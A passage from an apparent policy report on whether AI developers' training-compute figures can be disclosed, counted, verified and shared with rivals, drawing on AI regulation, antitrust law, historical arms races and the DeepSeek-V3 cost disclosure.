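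The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a compute figure. A developer must notify the Commission, with supporting evidence, within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Every provider of a general-purpose model must also document the model's training compute, training time and energy use, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request.

Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, say a developer can be taken to know that a model will pass the threshold once the developer has committed chips to the run, which they place between a few days and four weeks before training starts. The developer would then report the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration and the expected completion date. Since a large run typically takes two to six months, the Commission would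 learn of it long before the model existed. This early warning would help rivals pace themselves, but they don't receive it. The recommendations are the writers' own and don't bind the Commission.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make more information public but don't require developers to publish a compute figure. A developer whose model passes the threshold of 10^26 FLOP must publish safety documents about it. A rival can infer that the training run exceeded the threshold, but can't tell from the documents whether it used 1.1 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

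This choice matches the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned. The report recommended more transparency about training data, safety practices, testing before release and effects after release. Compute appears in its principles only as one possible way to decide which companies a rule covers. The recommendations were meant to hold companies to account and inform the public, not to help rivals watch one another. Neither accountability nor public information depends much on the size of a training run.

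### What a confidential report tells rivals

Developers can't learn one another's compute from reports that only a regulator sees. Each knows only that its rival had to file something. The regulator could tell them more with a public statement, even a vague one. If it announced that no developer had notified it of a run above 10^27 FLOP, that fact would become common knowledge without revealing any developer's exact figure.

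Even saying nothing could inform rivals if the regulator had promised to announce any run above a stated size. Take the assurance game with its original payoffs, in which a developer paces if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. It starts from even odds. Suppose the regulator learns of a racing developer's large run, and announces it, with probability *d*, and never raises a false alarm. If it announces nothing, the developer's belief that its rival is pacing becomes:

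*p* = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *d*)) = 1 ÷ (2 − *d*)

This is above two-thirds when *d* is above one half. A regulator that catches 80 per cent of large runs raises the belief to 0.83, so the developer paces. One that catches 40 per cent raises it only to 0.63, so the developer keeps racing.

None of the four sets of rules includes such a promise, and confidentiality provisions would restrict what officials could say. A regulator might also prefer to use what it knows to restrain a developer directly, which could make the race safer without developers learning anything about each other.

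### What counts towards the total

Two developers can do the same work and honestly declare different figures if they count different things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published guidelines on measuring training compute in 2024. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object to three of its recommendations, which are to let the method of calculation vary with the context, to count only end-to-end training, and to leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches (partly trained versions of a model that the developer abandons).

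They argue that such rules would let a developer leave out much of the computation that went into a model. A developer may train several versions and keep the best, in which case training the rejected versions was part of producing the final one. Casper and colleagues would count all the computation that a developer spends on a project, including creating data and training any "teacher" model whose answers the final model learns from. They would exclude the computation behind open models and datasets that the developer got free from others, partly because nobody may know how much was used. They would also exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules don't discourage it.

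Neither side is neutral. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply with the rules, and one of its three critics works for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

Erben and colleagues take a position between the two. They would count all computation that directly changes the parameters of the finished model, but would normally leave out the generation of general-purpose synthetic data (training data that another model produces). The table shows how much the choice changes the count for a hypothetical model, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

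| Activity | Compute used | Counting changes to the finished model | Counting the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Discarded branches | 5 | – | 5 |
| Generating synthetic data | 3 | – | 3 |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | 1 | 1 | – |
| **Declared total** | **23** | **15** | **22** |

The gap would be much wider if the project count included early experiments. Based on Denain and Wu's spending figures, a count of all research could be four to ten times as large as a count of the final run. That gap would easily exceed the difference in training compute between two close rivals.

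The compute behind synthetic data is especially hard to count. Erben and colleagues point out that compute goes into training the model that generates the data, generating the data, and training the new model on it. A developer may keep the best of ten generated answers or the best of a hundred, so the same piece of data can take very different amounts of compute to produce. The developer can also reuse the data for another model. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many from companies that don't disclose their compute.

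Casper and colleagues use the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to show how narrow accounting can mislead. DeepSeek reported a direct development cost of under $6 million, but that figure excluded the training of R1, a stronger DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from. The case is more complicated than their account suggests, because DeepSeek built R1 on an early version of V3, so adding the full compute of both models would count the shared part twice.

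Even the meaning of "one run" is uncertain. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 10 units of compute and then uses one more unit on each of three products made from it. Counting the base model, each product took 11 units, so the three figures add up to 33, but the developer used only 13. Developers also update their models often, and Erben and colleagues expect that some will move to continuous training with no clear start or end.

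The best rule for counting compute depends on what the figure is for. A regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to oversee may want a full count, so that nothing important is missed. Rivals comparing two models need both counted the same way, even if that leaves something out. The omission is harmless only if it removes a similar share of each total. If the final training run is 23 per cent of one developer's research computing and 10 per cent of another's, equal figures for the final run would hide a more than twofold difference in research computing.

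Some of this ambiguity can't be removed, because developers sometimes have to estimate, for instance when they buy answers from another company's model and don't know how much compute was used to produce them. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an itemised, auditable report that gives a reason for each estimate and exemption, much as companies explain the estimated value of assets in their financial accounts.

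Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a company publish how it divides its compute instead of how large its training runs are. It would log each job's chip-hours and purpose, then publish the share that went to improving capabilities. In their illustration, that share is 66 per cent without pacing and 20 per cent with it. The share is closer to what rivals need to know to see whether a company has slowed down. Measuring in chip-hours also avoids the problem that reinforcement learning gets fewer operations out of the same chips. But a company could appear to change pace by changing what it counts as capability research.

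### Checking a declared figure

A regulator can check a declared figure by calculating it in two ways. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report one estimate based on their hardware and another based on the model's parameters and data, using the same two formulas as outsiders. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something was wrong.

Suppose a developer says it ran 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, which comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If it also reports a trillion active parameters and 25 trillion training tokens, the second formula gives 1.5 × 10^26. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the regulator would accept this. If the developer reported only 4 trillion tokens, the second estimate would be 2.4 × 10^25, less than a tenth of the first, and the regulator would want an explanation. Electricity use could provide a third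 estimate.

This method requires few resources, and Erben and colleagues think that the EU already has the legal power to request the information. But the developer supplies all the inputs, so they could be consistent with each other and still be false. To confirm them directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. The test could also miss errors of a factor of two or three, which makes it too coarse for a rival trying to rank close competitors.

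Cloud companies can offer independent evidence when a developer rents chips from them. Their billing and performance-monitoring records show how many chips a customer had, how the chips were connected and how long the customer used them. It is easier to estimate an upper limit on the size of a training run from these records than an exact figure. The evidence is less independent if the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as at Google.

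A regulator could also compare a model's test results with its declared compute and investigate models that do unusually well. However, Mertens and colleagues found wide differences in efficiency, so a surprisingly good model may simply be an efficient one. Good results could justify further questions but would not prove the declaration false.

Employees know details about training compute that outsiders can't work out from formulas. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which would include reporting a false figure. A developer that misstates its compute may therefore struggle to keep everyone who knows the true number quiet.

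The share of compute that Dean and Larsen want companies to publish would itself need checking. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have a strong motive to mislead, but estimate that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points, a company that declared a share of 20 per cent could actually have a share of 26. Rivals could still distinguish 20 per cent from 66 per cent, but couldn't be sure that a developer had kept exactly to an agreed share.

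### Ruling out undeclared runs

An undeclared run is harder to deal with because there is no specific claim to test. An inspector needs to examine one set of records to confirm a declared run, but to rule out undeclared runs, the inspector needs to know about every cluster large enough for a big run, who controls it and what it has been used for.

Erben and colleagues describe several partial remedies. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Governments could also map large clusters using company announcements, records of chip sales, satellite images and energy use. This is easier because few organisations have enough chips. The main obstacle is jurisdiction. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments, especially the US government.

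Estimates of a developer's total compute can't rule out an undeclared training run either. A run on 100,000 H100s would use about 6 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, far less than the uncertainty in that estimate. Even the exact total wouldn't show whether a run had taken place, since the same chips could be serving customers.

Partial coverage can still reduce suspicion. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its rival has an undeclared run at 20 per cent, and thinks that such a run could equally well be on any of the rival's chips. If inspectors account for 90 per cent of those chips and find nothing, the chance falls to:

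(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If they account for only half the chips, it falls to 11 per cent. These figures are optimistic, because a developer hiding something would be less likely to put it where it knows inspectors look.

It may take a lower detection rate to deter undeclared runs than to reassure rivals that there are none. In Gan's model of two countries, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the assurance game, the regulator had to catch more than half of all large runs before a developer with even odds would slow down. A system that missed most undeclared runs could therefore discourage cheating but still leave honest developers too nervous to slow down, unless they trusted the penalties to work.

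Researchers have proposed a more complete system in which chips would record their own activity, regulators would regularly inspect the records, and governments would track chips from the factory onwards. Erben and colleagues think this could detect false figures and undeclared runs. But the technology isn't ready, and the system would need the cooperation of governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers around the world. Until then, they expect comprehensive verification to be hard without new laws or international agreements.

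### How much a check gives away

More thorough checks can expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state won't limit its weapons unless it can see that its rival has done the same, but inspections good enough to show this may also reveal where the rival's forces are and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency is high enough to prove compliance and low enough to keep each side secure. Otherwise, both sides keep arming, even though both would prefer a deal.

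Total training compute seems relatively safe to disclose because it reveals little about how a developer trained its model. Erben and colleagues count it as an advantage that outsiders can check compute from hardware use, without seeing proprietary details of the model. But if outsiders doubt the total and want to check it against the model itself, they need the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which a competitor would like to know. To verify how a company divides its compute, they may need the kind of log that Dean and Larsen describe, which would name unreleased models and the data used for each job. The locations of clusters, which companies had to report under Executive Order 14110, could also help a thief or saboteur.

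Rival states have no authority above them to hold such information, so the inspectors often answer to a rival. Companies in the same country share a government and a court system, so an auditor could examine a developer's full records and tell its rivals only that the declared figure was correct. This eases the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the rivals never see the records. But it depends on the auditor not leaking, and on rivals trusting an auditor whose work they can't inspect. The United States and China have no shared authority to appoint an auditor, and each government would have reason to suspect the other's auditors.

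### When telling a rival may break the law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to produce less is a textbook example, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could be treated the same way. According to Holland & Knight, the outcome depends largely on how a court classifies the agreement. A "naked" restriction, whose only purpose is to limit output, is illegal in itself, and a court is unlikely to excuse it on safety grounds. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court instead weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. Developers would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable than if they agreed to slow down together.

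Developers can exchange compute figures without agreeing on a limit, and competitors in many industries legally share statistics. But a court could treat the exchange as evidence of an agreement. For example, if two developers told each other the planned size of their next training runs and both then made them smaller, a court might infer that they had agreed to do so. Sharing plans is more suspicious than sharing past figures, but past figures are less useful for pacing.

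There is more to the conflict with antitrust law than legal caution. A cartel lasts longer if its members can see one another's output, because each then knows that the others will notice and retaliate if it produces more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers keep to a slower pace for the same reason. Antitrust officials worry about this effect. In one well-known case, concrete makers in Denmark charged more after the government published their prices.

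From 1996 until their withdrawal in 2023, US government guidelines offered some protection to surveys run by a third party. They were written for the health care industry, but companies elsewhere also consulted them. Competitors could generally contribute to a survey of prices and costs if the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each statistic and none accounted for more than 25 per cent of it. AI developers would have struggled to meet similar conditions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounts for about 28 per cent of the compute used by five developers, and Google DeepMind for 26 per cent. Figures three months old might also come too late for rivals to respond to a change of pace.

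Government involvement could reduce the antitrust risk. Amodei's essay mentions official mediation or antitrust waivers, and Holland & Knight thinks new legal protection may be needed because existing law only partly covers joint research. The embedded evaluators in his first step raise fewer problems, since each company can admit them without coordinating with anyone. A law requiring every developer to publish its compute would also make an agreement unnecessary, though any later deal to limit compute would still need legal protection.

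### Four ways to pass the figures on

The choice of recipient affects what rivals learn as well as the legal and commercial risks.

| Channel | What rivals learn | Is it common knowledge? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Each developer's figure | Yes | Everyone else learns it too, including foreign rivals |
| Report to a regulator | Only what the regulator announces | Only what the regulator announces | Rivals can't respond to what they don't know |
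| Third party that combines the figures | A total or an average | Yes, if it publishes the result | It can hide which developer changed course |
| Direct exchange | Each other's figures | Among those taking part | Greatest antitrust risk |

Publication helps most when developers need to see one another slow down, and it is legally safer than a private exchange, although a court could still treat a public statement aimed at rivals as part of a scheme. But publication also shows close rivals how close they are, and if Armstrong and colleagues are right, that leads them to cut corners. A confidential report to officials avoids this harm and lets them act on dangerous projects, but it can't help developers who are waiting for one another to slow down.

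Combining developers' figures doesn't keep them secret if only two developers take part, because each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. With more developers, the total can reveal cheating without identifying the cheat. Suppose five developers agree to keep their training runs at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and one secretly doubles its run. The average rises to 2.4 × 10^26, so the other four learn that somebody has cheated but not who. If they respond by racing, they punish one another as well as the cheat, which makes the threat to race harder to carry out and therefore less likely to deter cheating.

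A third party would be more useful if it checked each developer separately and published only whether that developer had kept its commitment. Rivals would learn who had broken a commitment without seeing anyone's compute figures. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, not their compute. An auditor could do both, but it would first need a compute commitment to check against. If the developers drew one up together without the government's approval, they would face the same antitrust risk as if they had exchanged the figures themselves.

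## What rivals did in other races when the facts came out

The models give different predictions about how developers would respond to accurate news of their rivals. Older rivalries show how some governments and companies responded to such news, though none involved a fact quite like training compute. Finished ships and missiles are most like AI capability, purchases of raw materials are most like compute, and abandoning a weapons project is most like a developer's decision to stop.

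### The British naval scare of 1909

Germany built its warships to a timetable set out in published laws, so the British knew the plan years ahead. In late 1908 they heard that German shipyards were already collecting material for battleships that the navy was not due to order until April 1909. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the Admiralty, the ministry in charge of the Royal Navy, had expected Germany to have at most 13 dreadnoughts, the newest type of large warship, by the spring of 1912. It now thought 17 likely and 21 possible, when Britain would have 18.

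Much of the evidence was good. After a shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, Trevor Dawson, an executive of the arms maker Vickers, walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship a month before the official order date. He also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's heavy guns and armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for half a year, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year. At the end of March 1909, Admiral Tirpitz, the German navy minister, admitted he had promised two contracts early. He said he had done so to get a better price and that the ships would not be finished any sooner.

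He was right about the dates. Neither ship entered service early, and in the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, fewer than its published plan allowed. The Admiralty knew a lot about Germany's excellent shipyards and gun factories but little about its slow armour deliveries and cumbersome naval bureaucracy, so it overestimated how quickly Germany would turn materials into ships. A developer that tried to infer a rival's capability from its compute could make the same mistake.

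Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. In 1909 the government took powers to order eight, four of them to be built only if Germany was ahead of schedule. On 29 March, Reginald McKenna, the British navy minister, publicly made a reassuring correction to his forecast. In July the government decided to build the extra four anyway, according to an MP's complaint in Hansard (1911), the official record of Parliament.

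One reason was that Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, so the British no longer trusted his assurances. They also worried about more than Germany's current programme. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, thought that what mattered was "what they can do when the need arises". Other explanations have little to do with German secrecy. Ministers pointed to new battleships in Austria and Italy, and Britain might have needed the ships soon in any case. Another MP, quoted in Hansard, calculated that the government had provided for 21 large ships where its predecessor had planned 20. If that calculation was right, the scare changed the timing of British building more than the total.

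### An exchange that never began

Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, wanted the British and German navies to exchange information about the ships they were building. He told Parliament in March 1911 that this would show that neither "was trying to steal a march upon the other". Three weeks later, an MP asked what use the exchange would be if Germany refused to limit its navy. According to Hansard, Grey replied that removing distrust would help to reduce spending.

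Germany gave Britain official completion dates for its ships in November 1910. The British navy's budget for 1911–12 still rose by £3.8 million to £44.4 million, with five more large ships, according to Hansard. The increase is weak evidence that the dates made no difference, because most of the construction money was for ships from earlier programmes. McKenna also described how good information saved money. The Admiralty forecast how strong other navies would be in the spring of 1914, then began its own ships as late as it could, since each took two years to build. A navy can delay like this if it knows its rival's timetable and can build quickly.

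Britain and Germany never completed a formal exchange agreement. *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) recounts that Captain Hugh Watson, the British naval attaché in Berlin, promoted one so eagerly that the Foreign Office reprimanded him. After his efforts failed, he grew more suspicious of Tirpitz. Winston Churchill, McKenna's successor, said in April 1912 that talks were still in progress (Hansard, 1912).

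Churchill had gone further in March, saying that Britain had nothing to hide about the scale of its shipbuilding, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. He announced that Britain would build two ships for every one Germany added to its plan, and would build fewer if Germany did. He publicly proposed a "holiday" from building battleships three times before 1914, but Germany's rulers opposed it, according to the International Churchill Society.

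This resembled the conditional pacing that AI leaders now describe, because it had a visible programme and a stated response to cheating. But a holiday would have preserved Britain's lead, so Germany had less to gain from it. By 1914 Britain had 45 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) built or under construction and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain 1898 1912*. The race did slow in its last years, but mainly because Germany needed the money for its army.

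### A treaty that relied on advance notice

The United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936, which legally required them to exchange building plans. Its aims were to limit naval armament and share information about construction, according to the preamble in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Japan had left the conference in January, after the others refused to let it have a navy as large as theirs, and Italy would not sign. Without Japan, the remaining countries could not agree on how many ships each should have, so they limited the size and guns of each ship and otherwise relied on advance notice of each other's building plans.

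According to the official text in the National Library of New Zealand, each party had to tell the others every year what it planned to build and give details of each ship before laying its keel. But a party could depart from its declared programme without delaying any ship, as long as it promptly told the others, so these notices would warn rivals of a build-up without slowing it down.

The three signatories had little reason to fear one another, but they did fear Japan. In February 1938 they asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say. They took the refusal as a sign that it was, and in June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had in fact begun the *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937.

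Declared figures could also be false. Germany agreed to similar rules in a separate treaty with Britain in 1937 and declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship was almost a fifth heavier, and Britain had no right to inspect it. In AI, a discrepancy of that size would be small compared with honest disagreements over how to count compute.

A protocol in the National Library of New Zealand's copy of the treaty records the signatories' hope that the system of notice would continue after the treaty ended. It didn't, because Britain suspended its obligations when war began in September 1939. Better information would probably not have saved the system, since Germany and Japan wanted territory they could get only by force. The treaty is therefore a poor test of what notice could do among rivals who would all prefer to hold back.

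### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and soon afterwards it launched Sputnik. The United States then worried for four years that it was behind. According to the CIA (1975), the dispute over Soviet strength came from an "information gap", which was closed in late 1961 by evidence from spies, intercepted messages and photographs.

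American intelligence agencies considered three possible Soviet missile programmes in 1960, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*. Either of the two larger programmes would threaten American bomber bases by early 1961, and even the smallest could devastate the main American cities during 1961. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* reports that newspapers credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of launchers and the United States with none, and that John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

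By September 1961, the agencies had used new information to lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The true number was probably about four. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had exaggerated his missile force, and secrecy had made the exaggeration hard to detect.

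The United States kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. Kennedy had expanded the programme early in 1961, before the new estimate, but he didn't cut it back afterwards. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, explained in a 1967 speech that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more within a few years, so the United States built a large force as insurance. He said it would not have needed so many if it had known more about Soviet plans.

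McNamara is convincing about the limits of the photographs, which showed existing launchers but not future ones. Likewise, a figure for a rival's last training run doesn't show how large the next will be. But his account also makes his own decisions look unavoidable. The air force had wanted even more missiles, and Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defence. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concludes that faulty estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and puts more weight on the shock of the Soviet successes. If so, correcting the estimates could have removed only some of the pressure to build, though it may have helped McNamara resist the air force's larger demands.

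In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union, which made Soviet weakness common knowledge. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly, many historians think, to make up for that weakness. The Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles faster than the United States and overtook it. In 1972, with about 1,600 Soviet land-based launchers built or under construction, the two countries agreed to freeze the number and not to interfere with each other's satellites. Both sides now wanted a limit, and they could verify it with satellites, which had not stopped the build-up in 1961.

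### The German bomb that did not exist

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began partly from fear that Germany would build one first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and some of the project's leading scientists were refugees who knew how good German physics was. In November 1944 Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, reached Strasbourg and found the papers of a leading German physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

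The project continued at full speed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the project because Germany had no bomb. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that most colleagues who shared his doubts wanted to see whether the bomb would work. He wrote that others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

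The Manhattan Project continued after the Alsos mission found that Germany had no atomic bomb, partly because secrecy kept many people on the project from learning of the finding. The government also had reasons to continue that didn't depend on Germany. It had already spent most of the $2 billion the project would eventually cost, and it was still at war with Japan. According to the physicist Joseph Rotblat, General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

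In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a developer may continue alone after its rival has stopped. The case also suggests that a reassured developer may find another rival to fear. An American company that learned its domestic competitors had all paused might still cite competition from China as a reason to continue.

### Concrete prices in Denmark

In the fifth case, publication did lead rivals to compete less. Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete had list prices, but they gave individual customers confidential discounts. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that each firm actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. It hoped that customers would use the figures to find cheaper suppliers and that firms would compete harder. Instead, average prices of the published grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, as Albaek, Mollgaard and Overgaard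 (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*

Albaek and colleagues concluded that publication had helped the firms to compete less. They found that neither busier builders nor concrete plants reaching full capacity explained much of the increase in prices.

Disclosure could have raised prices in at least two ways. It could have corrected exaggerated fears, if a firm that had been giving large discounts because it thought its rivals were doing the same learned that they weren't and raised its price. Or each firm could have seen that its rivals would now notice any secret discount and match it, so offering one would gain it few customers. Average prices alone can't show which mattered more.

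### How published figures help rivals hold back

George Stigler developed the second explanation in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Competing firms would earn more if they all kept prices high, but each would earn still more by secretly undercutting the others. Whether high prices last therefore depends on how easily rivals can detect a cut. Stigler thought governments unintentionally help firms keep prices high when they open sealed bids in public, because every bidder sees who undercut whom.

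*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see the market price but not one another's output. A low price is ambiguous evidence that a firm has produced too much, because demand may have fallen instead. The firms limit their output until the price falls below a certain level, then compete hard for a fixed time before limiting it again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, because cheating would be profitable if the firms ignored low prices.

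The same reasoning applies to pacing. Suppose two developers play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (4 each if both pace, 2 each if both race, 5 for racing alone) every period, and value the next period's payoff at 95 per cent of this one's. After an alarm, both race for a fixed number of periods and then return to pacing. There is a false alarm in 5 per cent of periods even when both pace. Cheating gains a developer 1 immediately, so it doesn't pay as long as:

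0.95 × (chance of an alarm if it cheats − 0.05) × (loss from the race that follows) ≥ 1

If a cheat sets off the alarm half the time, the threat of a two-period race is enough to deter cheating. The cheat would lose about 3.6 from that race, which makes the left side 1.5. If poor data mean that a cheat sets off the alarm only 10 per cent of the time, even the threat of racing forever is too weak, because the cheat would lose about 20.5 and the left side would be only 0.97. Better data can therefore make restraint possible and shorten the punishment, but false alarms would still make the developers race about 9 per cent of the time.

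### Why concrete makers held back and navies did not

Three differences seem to matter most: how fast a rival could respond, whether the figures covered what each side feared, and whether both sides would gain from mutual restraint.

| Case | Time needed to respond | Did the facts cover what was feared? | Would both sides gain from restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships, 1909 | Two years or more | The plan, but not what Germany could build | Doubtful, since it would preserve Britain's lead |
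| Naval treaty, 1936 | Two years or more | No, because Japan stayed outside | Not while Germany and Japan sought conquest |
| Missiles, 1961 | Several years | Current missiles, but not plans | Both governments thought so by 1972 |
| Atomic bomb, 1944 | Years | Germany, but not the Soviet Union | Not in the eyes of the US government |
| Concrete, 1993 | Days or weeks | Yes, for the published grades | Yes |

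When a rival cut its price, a concrete maker could wait, respond within days and lose few customers, but a navy that waited could be weaker for years. So the British and Americans cared a great deal about what their rivals could build later, which a count of existing ships or missiles did not show.

Speed was not enough, however, and the concrete makers also shared a goal, which was for everyone to charge more. Churchill could fully disclose Britain's programme and its response, but he could not make Germany want a permanent second place. The missile freeze came only when the two sides were roughly level, which counts against the idea that close rivals are always the most dangerous. It also needed a binding agreement, whereas the concrete makers apparently managed without one.

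These five cases are well known but not a representative sample, and four involve states at war or preparing for it. They can't show how often disclosure calms a rivalry.

### Where training runs fit

Training runs move more slowly than the concrete market but faster than battleship construction. A large run takes months, so a developer that notices a rival's run early might respond before the rival's model is finished. If the developer needs new data centres, its response could take as long as building a warship.

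Frontier models also become outdated faster than warships or missiles. A battleship remained useful for years, but better methods can make a model outdated within a year or so. A developer that skips one training run can catch up with the next, as a concrete maker can win back customers by lowering its price. But if reaching some level of capability first would give a developer a permanent advantage, skipping one run could be worse than falling behind by several battleships.

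A compute figure may most closely resemble the figure for Krupp's nickel. Both measure an input, and both can rise for several reasons. The Danish authority published prices, which the firms were competing on and could change at once. To get the same effect in AI, developers would need to see a more direct measure of one another's pace, such as test results for unreleased models or the share of compute that goes to capability research.

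Leading American developers do resemble the concrete makers in another way. They are few and answer to one government, which could require them all to report, including any that would prefer not to. Chinese developers would be outside such a rule, as Japan was outside the treaty of 1936.

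## What AI developers did when rivals' compute or pauses became known

AI developers have also had a few chances to react to news about their rivals. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the cost of training a strong model. Several companies have announced the size of their largest computing clusters, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported pausing some of their training. Other events coincided with each of these announcements, so the exact dates matter a lot in judging whether rivals were reacting to them.

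### DeepSeek's training bill

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in late December 2024, gave an unusually detailed account of the model's training compute and cost. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, made to comply with US export rules. Pretraining used 2.664 million of those hours, or 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, training cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek noted that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

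Outsiders could estimate V3's training compute and compare it with the chip-hours DeepSeek declared. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do that in the declared chip-hours, each chip had to run at about a third of its top speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a similar method and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek declared.

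The figure was therefore believable, and it was surprisingly low. Meta used 11 times as many hours, 30.84 million, on the better H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 performed as well or better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

### A month before the panic

Investors took a month to react to the V3 figure. Nvidia's shares reached a record in early January 2025, more than a week after the figure became public. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of what OpenAI charged for its comparable model, o1. DeepSeek's free app then topped Apple's US download chart. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, reducing the company's value by almost $600 billion. The same day, President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also thought cheaper methods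 could be good for American companies.

The delay suggests that the compute figure alone did not cause the panic. The figure probably contributed, because commentators who had ignored it in December quoted it in January, often as if it were the cost of R1. Investors would have had less reason to doubt the demand for chips if the model had been either worse or more expensive, and share prices can't show how much its performance and cost each mattered. The delay also shows that a figure on a public website doesn't become common knowledge until people read it and expect others to have read it.

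At the end of January, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's V3 was the real innovation and that Anthropic had already taken notice of it in December. He thought its cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in training costs, and that such savings usually lead companies to spend more on training because a more intelligent system is worth so much. This is the most direct response to the compute figure from the head of a US developer, but he was also defending export controls, which many people thought DeepSeek had shown to be useless.

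Sam Altman responded instead to R1. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reported that on 28 January he called it impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". BGR guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. OpenAI released a smaller version, o3-mini, three days later, but that matched Altman's 17 January estimate that it would ship in a couple of weeks. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reported that he also said OpenAI would mostly carry on with its research plans. The episode is therefore good evidence that a rival's success made OpenAI want to look faster, but weaker evidence that OpenAI sped up.

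The clearest change of policy concerned openness and had little to do with DeepSeek's compute figure. Goldman (2025), in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, treated the shock as a victory for freely available models. Within days, Altman said OpenAI was on the wrong side of history and needed a new open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI released models that anyone could download that August.

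### Spending plans after DeepSeek

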